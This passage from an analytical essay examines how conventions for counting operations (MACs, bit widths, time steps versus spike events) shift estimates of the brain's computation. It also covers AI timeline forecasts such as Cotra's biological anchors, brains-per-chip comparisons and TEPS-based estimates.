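| One accumulate per event | 10^14 | 200 billion | 32.5 million |
| Shiller's choice | 10^15 | 20 billion | 3.25 million |
| 50 FLOP per event | 5×10^15 | 4 billion | 650,000 |
| Sharma's choice | 10^16 | 2 billion | 325,000 |
| One FLOP per synapse per millisecond | 10^17 | 200 million | 32,500 |
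| Ma and Guo's maximum | 6.24×10^18 | 3.2 million | 520 |

Some of Sharma's conclusions hold under any convention. One is that humanity's energy could support far more machine computing than it does now. Both sides of that comparison are in FLOP/s, so the brain figure cancels out.

Comparisons with people do not hold up when the counting convention changes. Sharma calculates that by 2035, if efficiency rises tenfold, supplying one brain-equivalent per person would take half of the world's energy. Counting one accumulate per event would lower that to 0.5%, and using 1-millisecond steps would raise it to five times the world's energy. Sharma also finds the brain 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude more efficient than AI hardware. If the brain performs 10^14 operations per second on 20 watts, it performs 5×10^12 per joule, only five times his figure for the hardware.

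Ma and Guo's figure needs a further correction because it is in FP64, while Sharma's efficiency is for much narrower number formats. Sharma lists El Capitan at 5.9×10^10 FP64 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, the world's energy would support 190,000 brains by Ma and Guo's estimate, not 3.2 million.

Shiller does not state a bit width for his estimate of computing capacity. He starts from the equivalent of five million Nvidia Blackwell chips a year and 1.3×10^22 FLOP/s, or 2.6×10^15 FLOP/s per chip, which is between the B200's TF32 and FP16 rates in his own list of chip speeds. If future chips keep the same ratios between formats, using the B200's FP4 rate would raise his estimate of 3.25 million minds to about 22 million, and using its FP64 rate would lower it to 50,000.

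Shiller discusses the weaknesses of FLOP as a unit but thinks they should not rank high among the reasons for caution. He treats the share of computing that might go to digital minds as highly uncertain, with a range from 0.001% to 10%, or four orders of magnitude. But the accounting rules alone can move an estimate of the brain by more than that.

His alternative benchmark is Llama-2 7B, a small language model that needs 1.4×10^12 FLOP/s to process 100 tokens a second, at two FLOP per parameter for each token. A human brain needs about as much computing as one copy of that model if 64 synaptic events count as one FLOP, and as much as 70,000 copies if the estimate uses 1-millisecond steps. Two of his other benchmarks contain slips. He lists Llama-3 405B at 8×10^14 FLOP/s, ten times what the same rule gives. He also lists a mouse brain at 7×10^13, but dividing the human figure by 1,000, as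 he proposes, gives 10^12.

### Brains per chip

Dividing a chip's peak throughput by a brain estimate gives the number of brains the chip could supposedly run. The throughput and the estimate each depend on a convention. The table uses Nvidia's ratings for one Rubin GPU, which range from 33 teraflops in FP64 to 50 petaflops in NVFP4 with sparsity.

| Rule for the brain | FP64 | FP16 | FP8 | NVFP4, sparse |
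|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 events to a FLOP | 21 | 2,560 | 11,200 | 32,000 |
| One accumulate per event | 0.33 | 40 | 175 | 500 |
| One MAC per event | 0.17 | 20 | 88 | 250 |
| 50 FLOP per event | 0.007 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 10 |
| One FLOP per synapse per millisecond | 0.0003 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.5 |

The answers range from 32,000 brains per chip to 3,000 chips per brain, a spread of nearly eight orders of magnitude. Some of them combine mismatched units. An estimate that packs events into 64-bit words belongs in the FP64 column, where it gives 21 brains per chip.

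For synapses with 8-bit weights, the FP8 column applies, and there it makes no difference whether a synaptic event is counted as an accumulate or a MAC. The chip's matrix units perform a full MAC even when only the addition is needed, so each event uses two of the chip's rated operations, which gives 88 brains per chip. But matrix units work on dense blocks of numbers, and only one synapse in a thousand receives a spike in any given millisecond. If the chip processes every synapse in every step, it can run only 0.09 of a brain.

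Storing one byte per synapse in memory takes about 350 Rubins, which is more than the arithmetic requires in every case in the table except 1-millisecond steps in FP64. The bandwidth needed depends on whether the machine uses events or time steps. Reading a weight only when a spike arrives takes 10^14 bytes per second, which five Rubins can supply, while reading every weight every millisecond takes about 5,200 Rubins.

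Nvidia also gives specifications for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubins. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, the data centre's advertised 4-bit speed of 2×10^21 FLOP/s would be enough for two million brains, and its FP16 speed would be enough for 160,000. The GPUs have 12 petabytes of memory in total, enough for the synaptic weights of 120 brains.

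## How much do the conventions move forecasts of advanced AI?

At the present growth rate of AI training compute, a tenfold change in a brain estimate moves a forecast date by about a year and a half. If progress came only from cheaper chips, the same change would move it by nearly six years. The standard forecast based on brain estimates is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy. It estimates when somebody could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that could raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%.

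### From a brain estimate to a date

Cotra's central figure for the brain, which draws on Carlsmith's work, is 10^15 FLOP/s. She multiplied it by a billion seconds, about 32 years, the time she allowed for a baby to become an adult at peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

She called this the lifetime anchor. She doubted that engineers could match a child's efficiency, so she set the median requirement a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP. One of her reasons was that AI models need far more experience than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on 300 billion tokens, which she estimated to be about 100 human lifetimes of reading.

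The lifetime anchor got only 5% of the weight in her forecast. Another 65% went to neural networks of roughly the brain's size. She assumed that such a model would perform 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time a person would need for the same experience. She also assumed about one parameter for every 30 FLOP per subjective second, which gives 3×10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain. The training requirement is then

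training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the FLOP per subjective second, P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples that a model of that size needs. H, the effective horizon, is the number of subjective seconds in one example. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible for H, and her median requirements run from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP accordingly.

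The brain estimate enters this formula twice because it sets F and, through F, P. With α at about 0.8, a tenfold higher brain estimate raises the requirement 63-fold, which Cotra rounds to two orders of magnitude. A change of unit should count only once. Counting the brain in MACs instead of FLOP halves both F and the number of operations per parameter, so the model keeps its 3×10^14 parameters. An author who halves F but not the operations per parameter mistakenly halves the parameter count too.

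The genome anchor, with 10% of the weight, fixes P at 7.5×10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome, so the brain estimate enters the calculation only once. The evolution anchor, also at 10%, adds up the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons, which comes to 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP. It depends on the counting rule even though it doesn't use the human brain estimate. Cotra gave each animal the 10,000 FLOP/s of a nematode worm with about 7,500 synapses, or roughly one FLOP per synapse per second. Counting an update to every synapse each millisecond would raise the anchor to nearly 10^44 FLOP. She reserved the last 10% of the weight for the possibility that every anchor is too low.

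Cotra compared the compute required with the compute somebody could afford, which is FLOP per dollar times dollars spent. She started from about 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020, doubling every 2.5 years. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2040, after which spending would level off at 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She also let the requirement fall over time as algorithms improve. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, summarizes the result as a 10% chance of advanced AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

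Her inputs for 2025 multiply to 4×10^26 FLOP, growing by about 0.27 orders of magnitude a year. Ignoring algorithmic progress, such runs would reach the lifetime anchor's median of 10^27 FLOP in 2026. If the brain estimate were ten times higher, they would reach the new median of 10^28 in 2030. The gap of 3.7 years is one order of magnitude divided by 0.27, and the same division works for any requirement:

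shift in years = log₁₀(factor) / yearly growth of compute in orders of magnitude

The requirement itself drops out, so the rule gives the shift even to a reader who distrusts the date.

### Years per order of magnitude

The growth rate matters as much as the factor. The table's rates come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, except in the second row, which divides out the growth in the length of training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training runs are getting 1.4 times longer each year and expects them to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027.

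| What grows | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Years for a tenfold change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of frontier training runs | 5× | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| The same, if runs stop getting longer | 3.6× | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 0.17 | 5.8 |

Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2, so spending and chip prices together account for all the growth in the top row, with spending responsible for about three quarters of it. No company can raise its spending at that pace for decades, and once spending levels off, the trend will be close to the bottom row. The choice of counting convention therefore has little effect on forecasts for the next few years but a large effect on forecasts for the middle of the century.

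The next table applies the rule to the conventions from earlier sections.

| Change on one side only | Factor | Shift at 5× a year | Shift at 1.49× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACs counted as FLOP | 2 | 5 months | 1.7 years |
| The V100's FP16 speed in place of its FP32 speed | 8 | 1.3 years | 5.2 years |
| 50 FLOP per synaptic event instead of 1 | 50 | 2.4 years | 9.8 years |
| 64 events to a FLOP instead of 1 | 64 | 2.6 years | 10.4 years |
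| 1-millisecond time steps instead of events | 1,000 | 4.3 years | 17 years |

The 50 FLOP are a claim about neurons, so they enter Cotra's neural-network formula twice and the shift nearly doubles.

### The precision behind Cotra's prices

Cotra does not specify a bit width for her brain estimate, but her hardware prices start from 16-bit computation. This follows from a passage, quoted by Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, in which Cotra expects a roughly twofold gain from moving to 8-bit computation "rather than 16-bit".

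The arithmetic agrees. Cotra's reference machine was Nvidia's V100, rented at about $1 an hour and kept about a third busy. Nvidia (2019) rates the chip at 125 teraflops in FP16 and 15.7 in FP32. An hour at a third of the FP16 speed gives

125×10^12 × 3,600 / 3 = 1.5×10^17 FLOP per dollar

which is close to her 10^17. In FP32 it would be 1.9×10^16, five times too low.

Her forecast therefore treats each FLOP in the brain estimate as one FP16 operation. The table shows what the lifetime anchor would cost on a V100 if its operations were counted in each of several units.

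| Unit for the brain | Unit for the chip | Lifetime anchor | Operations per dollar | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 FLOP | FP16 FLOP | 10^24 | 1.5×10^17 | $6.7 million |
| FP16 MACs | FP16 MACs | 5×10^23 | 7.5×10^16 | $6.7 million |
| Bit-operations, 256 per MAC | Bit-operations, 256 per MAC | 1.3×10^26 | 1.9×10^19 | $6.7 million |
| FP16 MACs | FP16 FLOP | 5×10^23 | 1.5×10^17 | $3.3 million |
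| FP16 FLOP | FP32 FLOP | 10^24 | 1.9×10^16 | $53 million |

When both sides of the comparison use the same unit, the conversion factor cancels, and neither the cost nor the date changes. In the last two rows, the unit changes on only one side. If training compute keeps growing at its present rate, the MAC error makes the forecast date five months earlier and the FP32 error makes it 1.3 years later.

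The brain anchor and the chip's performance per dollar also need to be converted by the same rule. By the product rule, 10^24 FP16 operations equal 4×10^24 8-bit operations. But a chip that follows the linear rule performs only twice as many 8-bit operations as FP16 operations per dollar, so converting the anchor to 8-bit operations would seem to double its cost.

Time steps work the same way. For a machine that can't skip idle synapses, a forecaster can count every 1-millisecond update and use the machine's full speed, or count only spikes and divide the speed by 1,000. Counting only spikes but using the full speed brings the forecast date forward by 4.3 years, as shown in the earlier table.

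Restating an estimate in 8-bit units should not change a forecast, but deciding that 8 bits are enough should, because that is a claim about the brain. If a synapse needs only an 8-bit operation where Cotra assumed a 16-bit one, the number of operations stays at 10^24 but each costs less to run. On Nvidia's Rubin, which is 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in FP16, this makes the forecast date 11 months earlier at the present growth of training compute, or 3.7 years earlier if only chip prices improve.

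Forecasters don't always know which unit they are pricing. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked tournament participants to predict the price of one GFLOPS "with a widely-used processor". The question, as Hadshar gives it, doesn't specify a bit width, and on a V100 the choice between FP16 and FP64 changes the price 16-fold. Many participants also relied on an outdated Wikipedia table and predicted higher prices for later years than chips had already achieved. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070.

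### One-off jumps in the hardware trend

The V100 gained its eightfold advantage in FP16 over FP32 in one step, through new matrix units. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Volta Unveiled* describes these units, each of which multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of FP16 numbers per cycle, using 64 fused multiply-adds, or 128 FLOP. The chip's 640 matrix units therefore perform 81,920 FLOP per cycle, while its 5,120 general cores perform 10,240 in FP32. By the linear rule, halving the bit width explains a factor of two, and the specialized design explains the remaining factor of four.

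Each reduction in bit width raises performance per dollar only once. Suppose that performance per dollar at a fixed bit width doubles every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed, and that chips switch from 16 to 8 bits during a five-year period. Performance per dollar then rises eightfold, fourfold from the trend and twofold from the switch. Someone who fits a smooth curve to the period finds a doubling every 20 months and expects a 4,096-fold gain over the next 20 years, whereas the underlying trend gives 256-fold. Treating the one-time switch as part of the trend therefore makes the forecast 16 times too high, which is equivalent to ten years of progress at Cotra's rate.

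Cotra avoided this mistake by keeping the yearly rate separate from a one-time gain of about sixfold, which she expected from specialized chips over the following five to ten years. This gain combined a factor of two from 8-bit arithmetic with a factor of three from reducing the overhead of communication between parts of the chip. Epoch AI avoided the mistake in an earlier study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 by measuring every chip in FP32. Its series therefore has no jumps from changes in number format, but it also leaves out most of what a V100 offers someone training a neural network.

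Epoch AI's current estimate that performance per dollar grows 49% a year averages over jumps caused by new chips. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending. A forecast that starts just before such a jump looks pessimistic a year later, and one fitted to data spanning the jump looks too optimistic.

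### Whether a brain estimate constrains the date

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) claims that this arithmetic tells us little about when advanced AI will arrive. The dialogue opens in 1988 with an imaginary Moravec predicting strong AI for about 2010, and it treats Cotra's report as a later forecast of the same kind. Yudkowsky argues that people can rarely predict when a new invention will arrive until it is about two years away. He also expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. On separate grounds, he thought Cotra's dates were too late.

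His criticism is hard to answer by refining the brain estimate. He notes that Cotra's proposal would take ten trillion times the computation of a single human brain, the benchmark that earlier forecasts had used. That is a gap of 13 orders of magnitude, almost three times as many as counting conventions produce, and most of the gap comes from assumptions about how machines learn.

Cotra defends the anchors on the grounds that they cover a very wide range. She thought it about 90% likely that the evolution anchor's computation, or less, would be enough, and supported this with AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Its training took about 10^23 FLOP, less than one second of evolution's computation by her figures. If engineers were no better than natural selection, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals. Holden Karnofsky, in *“Biological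 anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but still valued the method as a way of bounding the date of advanced AI. This more modest claim is less affected by the choice of units, since moving a bound by two or three years rarely changes what anyone would do.

A 2023 paper used brain estimates to put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%. This was partly because it assumed that AI must run for $25 an hour and, according to a commenter who disputed it, that imitating each spike at a synapse takes 1 to 10 million FLOP. With 10^14 synaptic events a second, the low end is 10^20 FLOP/s. Running that for $25 an hour would require computation about 100,000 times cheaper than on V100s at Cotra's 2020 prices, which would take 29 years if FLOP per dollar grew 49% a year. Cotra's own brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s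 takes 24 V100s at one-third utilization, or $24 an hour, so on her figure the price condition had been met in 2020. The estimates differ on how much computation it takes to imitate neurons, so converting units would not settle the disagreement. The commenter asked why, if a biological neuron is ten million times more efficient than an artificial one, machines already outperform brains at so many tasks.

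### What the later record shows

In 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She had come to think that automating most AI research would be transformative enough, which lowered her estimate of the computation required. She also found that her 2020 estimate of the price of computation was too high. The newer A100 gave two to three times as much computation per dollar, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, and chips were in use about half the time instead of a third. Together these price corrections come to almost a factor of ten, more than the step from FP32 to FP16 on a V100.

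Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes most of the remaining error to algorithmic progress. He relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, which compares the forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Cotra expected the compute needed for a given result to fall by a factor of about 1.3 a year, based mainly on one study of image classifiers, but it fell by a factor of about 3. Alexander says that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected a combined gain from hardware, spending and algorithms of 3.6-fold a year, but the actual gain was 10.7-fold.

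Alexander describes the forecast as covering twelve orders of magnitude. That takes 22 years at the expected growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, and 12 years at the actual rate of 10.7-fold. The error in the growth rate therefore shifted the forecast by ten years, while a tenfold error in the requirement would shift it by 1.8 years at the expected rate and one year at the actual rate. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, its median date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

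Alexander also found that dropping every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the result. He credits Yudkowsky with expecting earlier dates, but says that no new paradigm has arrived and that scaling has mostly worked as Cotra assumed. Yudkowsky's supporters reply that the reasoning models of 2024, which use extra computation when they answer, are a new paradigm.

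David Schneider-Joseph, whose comment Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*, objects to a different step. Cotra judged that engineers' designs would be about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than nature's, give or take one. Among other things, she compared dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and the energy efficiency of a V100 with the brain's. He points out that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they are weak evidence about AI algorithms in 2020.

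The V100 comparison also depends on units. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5×10^13 FLOP per joule, while a 300-watt V100 gets 4.2×10^11 in FP16 or 5.2×10^10 in FP32. The chip is therefore less efficient than the brain by 2.1 orders of magnitude in FP16 and 3.0 in FP32.

### Brain estimates in current forecasts

Some prominent forecasts no longer use a brain estimate, so the number of synapses in the brain doesn't affect them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It estimates the compute this requires by extrapolating from the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

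Brain estimates remain useful for comparison with actual training runs. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, close to the 4×10^26 that Cotra's inputs imply for 2025. That is 500 times her lifetime anchor and half the median she set for that anchor. The table recalculates the anchor under other counting rules, using 10^14 synaptic events per second in every row except the one for her own estimate.

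| Rule for the brain | Lifetime anchor, FLOP | Grok 4 as a multiple | Years of growth at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 events to a FLOP | 1.6×10^21 | 320,000 | 7.9 |
| One accumulate per event | 10^23 | 5,000 | 5.3 |
| Cotra's 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^24 | 500 | 3.9 |
| 50 FLOP per event | 5×10^24 | 100 | 2.9 |
| One FLOP per synapse per millisecond | 10^26 | 5 | 1.0 |

Grok 4 exceeds the anchor under every rule in the table, and world economic growth has not risen tenfold. The unadjusted anchor was therefore too low for the methods xAI used, unless the economic effects are still to come. This supports Cotra's decision to raise it, but how much she needed to raise it depends on the rule. Her median of 10^27 FLOP is a thousand times her own anchor but only ten times the anchor that counts time steps.

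The totals for training runs don't include bit width either. A developer who moves a Rubin cluster from FP16 to FP8 can report up to 4.4 times as many FLOP from the same chips in the same time, which would look like 11 months of progress on a chart of training compute.

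## Would measures of communication or of finished tasks avoid the problem?

Two kinds of comparison need no rule for converting synaptic events into arithmetic. One compares the number of messages neurons send each second with the number a computer can pass around inside itself. This avoids the problem until someone converts the result into FLOP/s. The other counts the operations of a machine that already does part of the brain's work and scales up to the whole brain. This gives a figure in FLOP/s without counting synapses, but the figure depends on which machine does the task and on how many bits its numbers have.

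### Traversed edges per second

The Graph500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they search a graph, which is a set of points, called vertices, joined by lines, called edges. The test program builds a huge random graph, picks 64 starting points, and from each one finds every vertex it can reach, first the direct neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. The score, in traversed edges per second (TEPS), is the number of edges in the searched part of the graph divided by the search time. The search involves hardly any arithmetic, so the score depends mostly on memory bandwidth and on the network between processors.

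A brain can't run this test. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) instead treats neurons as vertices and synapses as edges, and counts one traversal whenever a spike reaches a synapse:

brain TEPS = synapses × spikes per second = (1.8 to 3.2)×10^14 × (0.1 to 2) ≈ 0.18×10^14 to 6.4×10^14

For a brain, traversed edges per second (TEPS) means synaptic events per second. Computers have measured TEPS scores to compare with this figure, and the unit doesn't specify a bit width. AI Impacts also argued that spikes carry nearly all of the brain's long-distance traffic and are easier to count than its computations. It added that communication probably limits brains, as it does large computers. Carlsmith included communication as one of his four methods, but discussed it only briefly and did not vet the estimates.

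The comparison assumes that following an edge is about as much work as delivering a spike. AI Impacts considered whether a spike might carry more information than a traversal, and one of its researchers expected this to matter by less than a factor of two. The graphs also average 32 edges per vertex, while the brain has 3,600 to 6,400 synapses per neuron. AI Impacts expected this to make little difference, because search time depends mainly on the total number of edges.

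A larger problem is that the score includes edges the program never checks. A fast program can go through the neighbours of each unvisited vertex and stop as soon as it finds one that the search has already reached, which can let it skip most of the edges. Several entries on the Graph500 list use this shortcut. TEPS therefore resembles the dense count in *NeuroBench*, which includes operations that a machine can skip. A simulated neuron can't use this shortcut, because it must add up every spike it receives.

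In 2014 the top machine on the list, IBM's Sequoia, reached 24 trillion TEPS, just inside the bottom of the brain's range. In November 2025 Nvidia announced 410 trillion TEPS, well inside the range, on 8,192 of its H100 chips. That result moved the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku down to second place, according to RIKEN's *Results of the World Supercomputer Rankings for “Fugaku” (November 2025)* (2025). The graph Nvidia used had 20 times as many vertices as a brain has neurons, but only a fifth to a ninth as many edges as a brain has synapses.

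Each H100 traversed about 50 billion edges per second. The RTX 4090 that simulated a square millimetre of cortex processed about 3.6 billion synaptic events per second, 14 times fewer. It has roughly a third of the H100's memory bandwidth, which explains part of the gap. The rest is presumably because the simulation also has to add weights and update neurons, and cannot skip any edges. A machine that matches the brain in TEPS could therefore still be several times too slow to simulate it in real time.

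### Converting TEPS to FLOP/s

To convert its TEPS estimate for the brain into FLOP/s, AI Impacts compared the two measures in computers. *The cost of TEPS* took the eight fastest machines on the Graph500 list and looked up their FP64 speeds on LINPACK. Some had used only part of their hardware for the graph test (China's Tianhe-2 used 6% of its cores), so AI Impacts reduced their FLOP/s in proportion. The machines achieved about 1 to 2 billion TEPS (GTEPS) per trillion FLOP/s (TFLOP/s), with a mean of 1.7 and a median of 1.9. AI Impacts cites the mean but divides by the median, which makes little difference, and gets 9×10^15 to 3.4×10^17 FLOP/s for the brain.

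A ratio of 1.9 GTEPS per TFLOP/s amounts to about 530 FLOP per traversed edge. The conversion assigns that number to each synaptic event, which is five times the top of Carlsmith's range, without using any fact about neurons. The number is how much arithmetic a supercomputer of the time could do while it followed one edge. Doubling a chip's arithmetic units without changing its memory or network would therefore double this estimate of the brain. AI Impacts acknowledges that it has not investigated whether the ratio is similar in brains.

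Eight machines are also a small sample, and several of them were different-sized versions of the same design, IBM's Blue Gene/Q, which dominated the top of the list.

Newer machines give very different ratios of TEPS to FLOP/s. In June 2025, Graph500 listed Fugaku at 204,068 GTEPS, and TOP500's *Highlights* (2025) listed it at 442,000 TFLOP/s on LINPACK. The American supercomputer Frontier has about three times Fugaku's LINPACK speed but a seventh of its TEPS. For the H100, The Chip Letter's *GPU Compute* estimates that 550,000 chips provide about 14 exaflops in FP64 or 400 exaflops in TF32, or about 25 and 730 TFLOP/s per chip. The table applies each ratio to AI Impacts' range for the brain.

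| Machine and unit | GTEPS per TFLOP/s | FLOP per traversed edge | Brain estimate, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight supercomputers, 2014, FP64 LINPACK | 1.9 | 530 | 9×10^15 to 3.4×10^17 |
| Fugaku, June 2025, FP64 LINPACK | 0.46 | 2,200 | 4×10^16 to 1.4×10^18 |
| Frontier, June 2025, FP64 LINPACK | 0.022 | 46,000 | 8×10^17 to 3×10^19 |
| 8,192 H100s, November 2025, FP64 peak | 2.0 | 510 | 9×10^15 to 3.3×10^17 |
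| The same H100s, TF32 peak | 0.069 | 14,500 | 2.6×10^17 to 9×10^18 |

The H100s match the 2014 ratio in FP64, but partly by coincidence. The H100 figure uses peak speed, while the 2014 figure used measured speed, and the H100s in such clusters are about a third faster than the average implied by The Chip Letter's totals. In TF32, which is much closer to what the chip does in AI work, the ratio is 29 times lower. AI Impacts' only reason for choosing FP64 was that supercomputer lists use it.

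Software also affects the ratio. The June list includes two other H100 clusters, and at eight chips per node they reached 12 and 31 GTEPS per chip, compared with 50 in November's record run. Frontier's poor score may also be partly due to its search program, which is listed as a derivative of Fugaku's.

In a 2015 forecast, AI Impacts also assumed that TEPS and FLOP/s rise together. It estimated that matching the brain's TEPS cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. FLOP per dollar had been growing tenfold every four years, so it expected TEPS per dollar to do the same and the price to fall to $100 an hour in seven to thirteen years, between 2022 and 2028. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the record run cost about $0.04 per GTEPS-hour, compared with $0.26 on Sequoia. That is a 6.5-fold improvement in eleven years, whereas the forecast implied more than 500-fold. Matching the brain's TEPS would still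 cost roughly $700 to $26,000 an hour. Rental prices include the owner's profit, which the earlier estimate left out, but no plausible profit margin would account for the shortfall.

### Scaling up from a task

Moravec's retina estimate was an early example of matching tasks. The general formula is

brain FLOP/s = FLOP/s the machine uses for the task / share of the brain that does the task

A measure of finished tasks does not refer to synapses or firing rates. It also avoids an objection to counting synaptic events, which is that nobody has shown that thinking requires all of them.

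The engineer Eric Drexler made several such comparisons in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). One used Deep Speech 2, Baidu's speech recognizer, which needs about 10^9 FLOP/s to keep up with a speaker and makes about as many errors as a person. A machine with 10^15 FLOP/s could run a million copies. If recognizing speech takes a thousandth of the brain, the machine does the work of 1,000 brains, so one brain corresponds to 10^12 FLOP/s. Drexler treated the share of the brain that each task uses as uncertain, but found that plausible values put a 10^15 FLOP/s machine at about ten brains or more. He concluded that it exceeds the brain's "basic functional capacity", so his figure is an amount that should be more than enough. It leaves out the computation used in training, which he spread over all the copies of a system that people run afterwards.

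Carlsmith applied the method to vision using EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that uses 10^9 FLOP per image. He assumed the brain handles ten images a second, which would take the classifier 10^10 FLOP/s. To scale this up, he had to decide how much of the visual cortex, the part of the brain's surface that processes sight, does an equivalent job. His range of 10^13 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s is 1,000 to 30 million times the classifier's rate, so almost all of the estimate comes from the scaling.

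Suppose the visual cortex does a tenth of the brain's computing. If naming objects takes up 10% of the visual cortex, the estimate for the whole brain is 10^12 FLOP/s, and if it takes up 0.1%, the estimate is 10^14. Nobody knows which share is closer to the truth, and the question may not have a definite answer. The same neurons can help to name an object, judge its distance and guide a hand towards it, so the shares for separate tasks could add up to more than 100%. Carlsmith gave the method less weight than synapse counts, partly for this reason. He was also unsure how many FLOP/s it would take to reproduce fully what the cortex does.

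### Choosing the machine and its bit width

A different classifier would have given a different estimate for the brain. ResNet-152 needs 16 times as many operations per image as EfficientNet-B1 and is slightly less accurate, so matching the brain to ResNet-152 would give a figure 16 times higher. Better algorithms lower every task-based estimate even though the brain has not changed.

The estimate also depends on how people count the machine's operations. Counting each multiply-accumulate as one FLOP instead of two, as Carlsmith apparently did with EfficientNet, halves the estimate. Bit width matters more. At peak speed, one Rubin GPU could supply 10^13 FLOP/s each to 13 brains on its general FP32 units, or to 1,750 brains in FP8.

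Comparing finished tasks improves on counting synapses in one way, because we can test how much precision a task needs. Neuroscientists don't yet know how many bits a synapse needs, but anyone can store a classifier's numbers in 8 bits and check whether it still recognizes the images. If accuracy holds, 8-bit operations are enough for that task. We would still be assuming that they are enough for the rest of the brain.

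"Human level" is hard to define even for a narrow task. The standard test for image classifiers has 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog that most people can't tell apart. A classifier can beat an ordinary person on it and still miss much of what the person takes in at a glance, such as where things are and what is about to fall over. Animal experiments can understate what an animal recognizes. A bee might recognize the right pattern 90% of the time but fly to the right lever only 60% of the time. Someone who matched a classifier to the 60% would underestimate the bee and choose too weak a machine.

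Running a system also takes much less computation than training it. Carlsmith notes that ResNet-152 takes about 10^10 FLOP to classify an image but took about 10^19 to train. Task matching estimates only the computation needed to run a system, but a forecast of when somebody could build one has to account for training.

### Task matching with language models

The best-known task comparisons, Drexler's and Carlsmith's, are older than today's language models, and comparisons with language models often assume a figure for the brain instead of estimating one. A writer in the online discussion *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* starts with 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP for each token a model produces. At those figures, the brain could run the model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second, and the writer concludes that models don't think faster than people in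 any meaningful sense. Because the calculation assumes 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, its result can't be used to check that figure.

Running the calculation forwards gives a much lower number. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token needs about 2×10^12 FLOP per token, at two FLOP per parameter. People speak at three or four tokens a second, so the model can keep up with a speaker on about 7×10^12 FLOP/s. But speaking speed is a poor measure of thinking, because people think of things they never say and many models write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

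It is better to compare whole pieces of work. Suppose the model spends a million tokens on a job that takes a person eight hours, and does it equally well. It uses 2×10^18 FLOP, and eight hours is 28,800 seconds, so

2×10^18 FLOP / 28,800 s ≈ 7×10^13 FLOP per second of the person's time

The calculation doesn't include the share of the brain used, because the person brought a whole brain to the job. The result is an amount of computing sufficient for that job with that model. It doesn't measure the brain's capacity for other work, and it is proportional to the number of tokens. An agent that needs 100 million tokens, because it rereads its files or makes false starts, uses 7×10^15 FLOP/s by the same formula.

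The answer still can't be applied to a machine without a bit width. At peak speed, a Rubin would process the million tokens in 500 seconds in FP16 or 57 seconds in NVFP4. Both would take longer in practice, because memory limits a chip's speed when it generates text.
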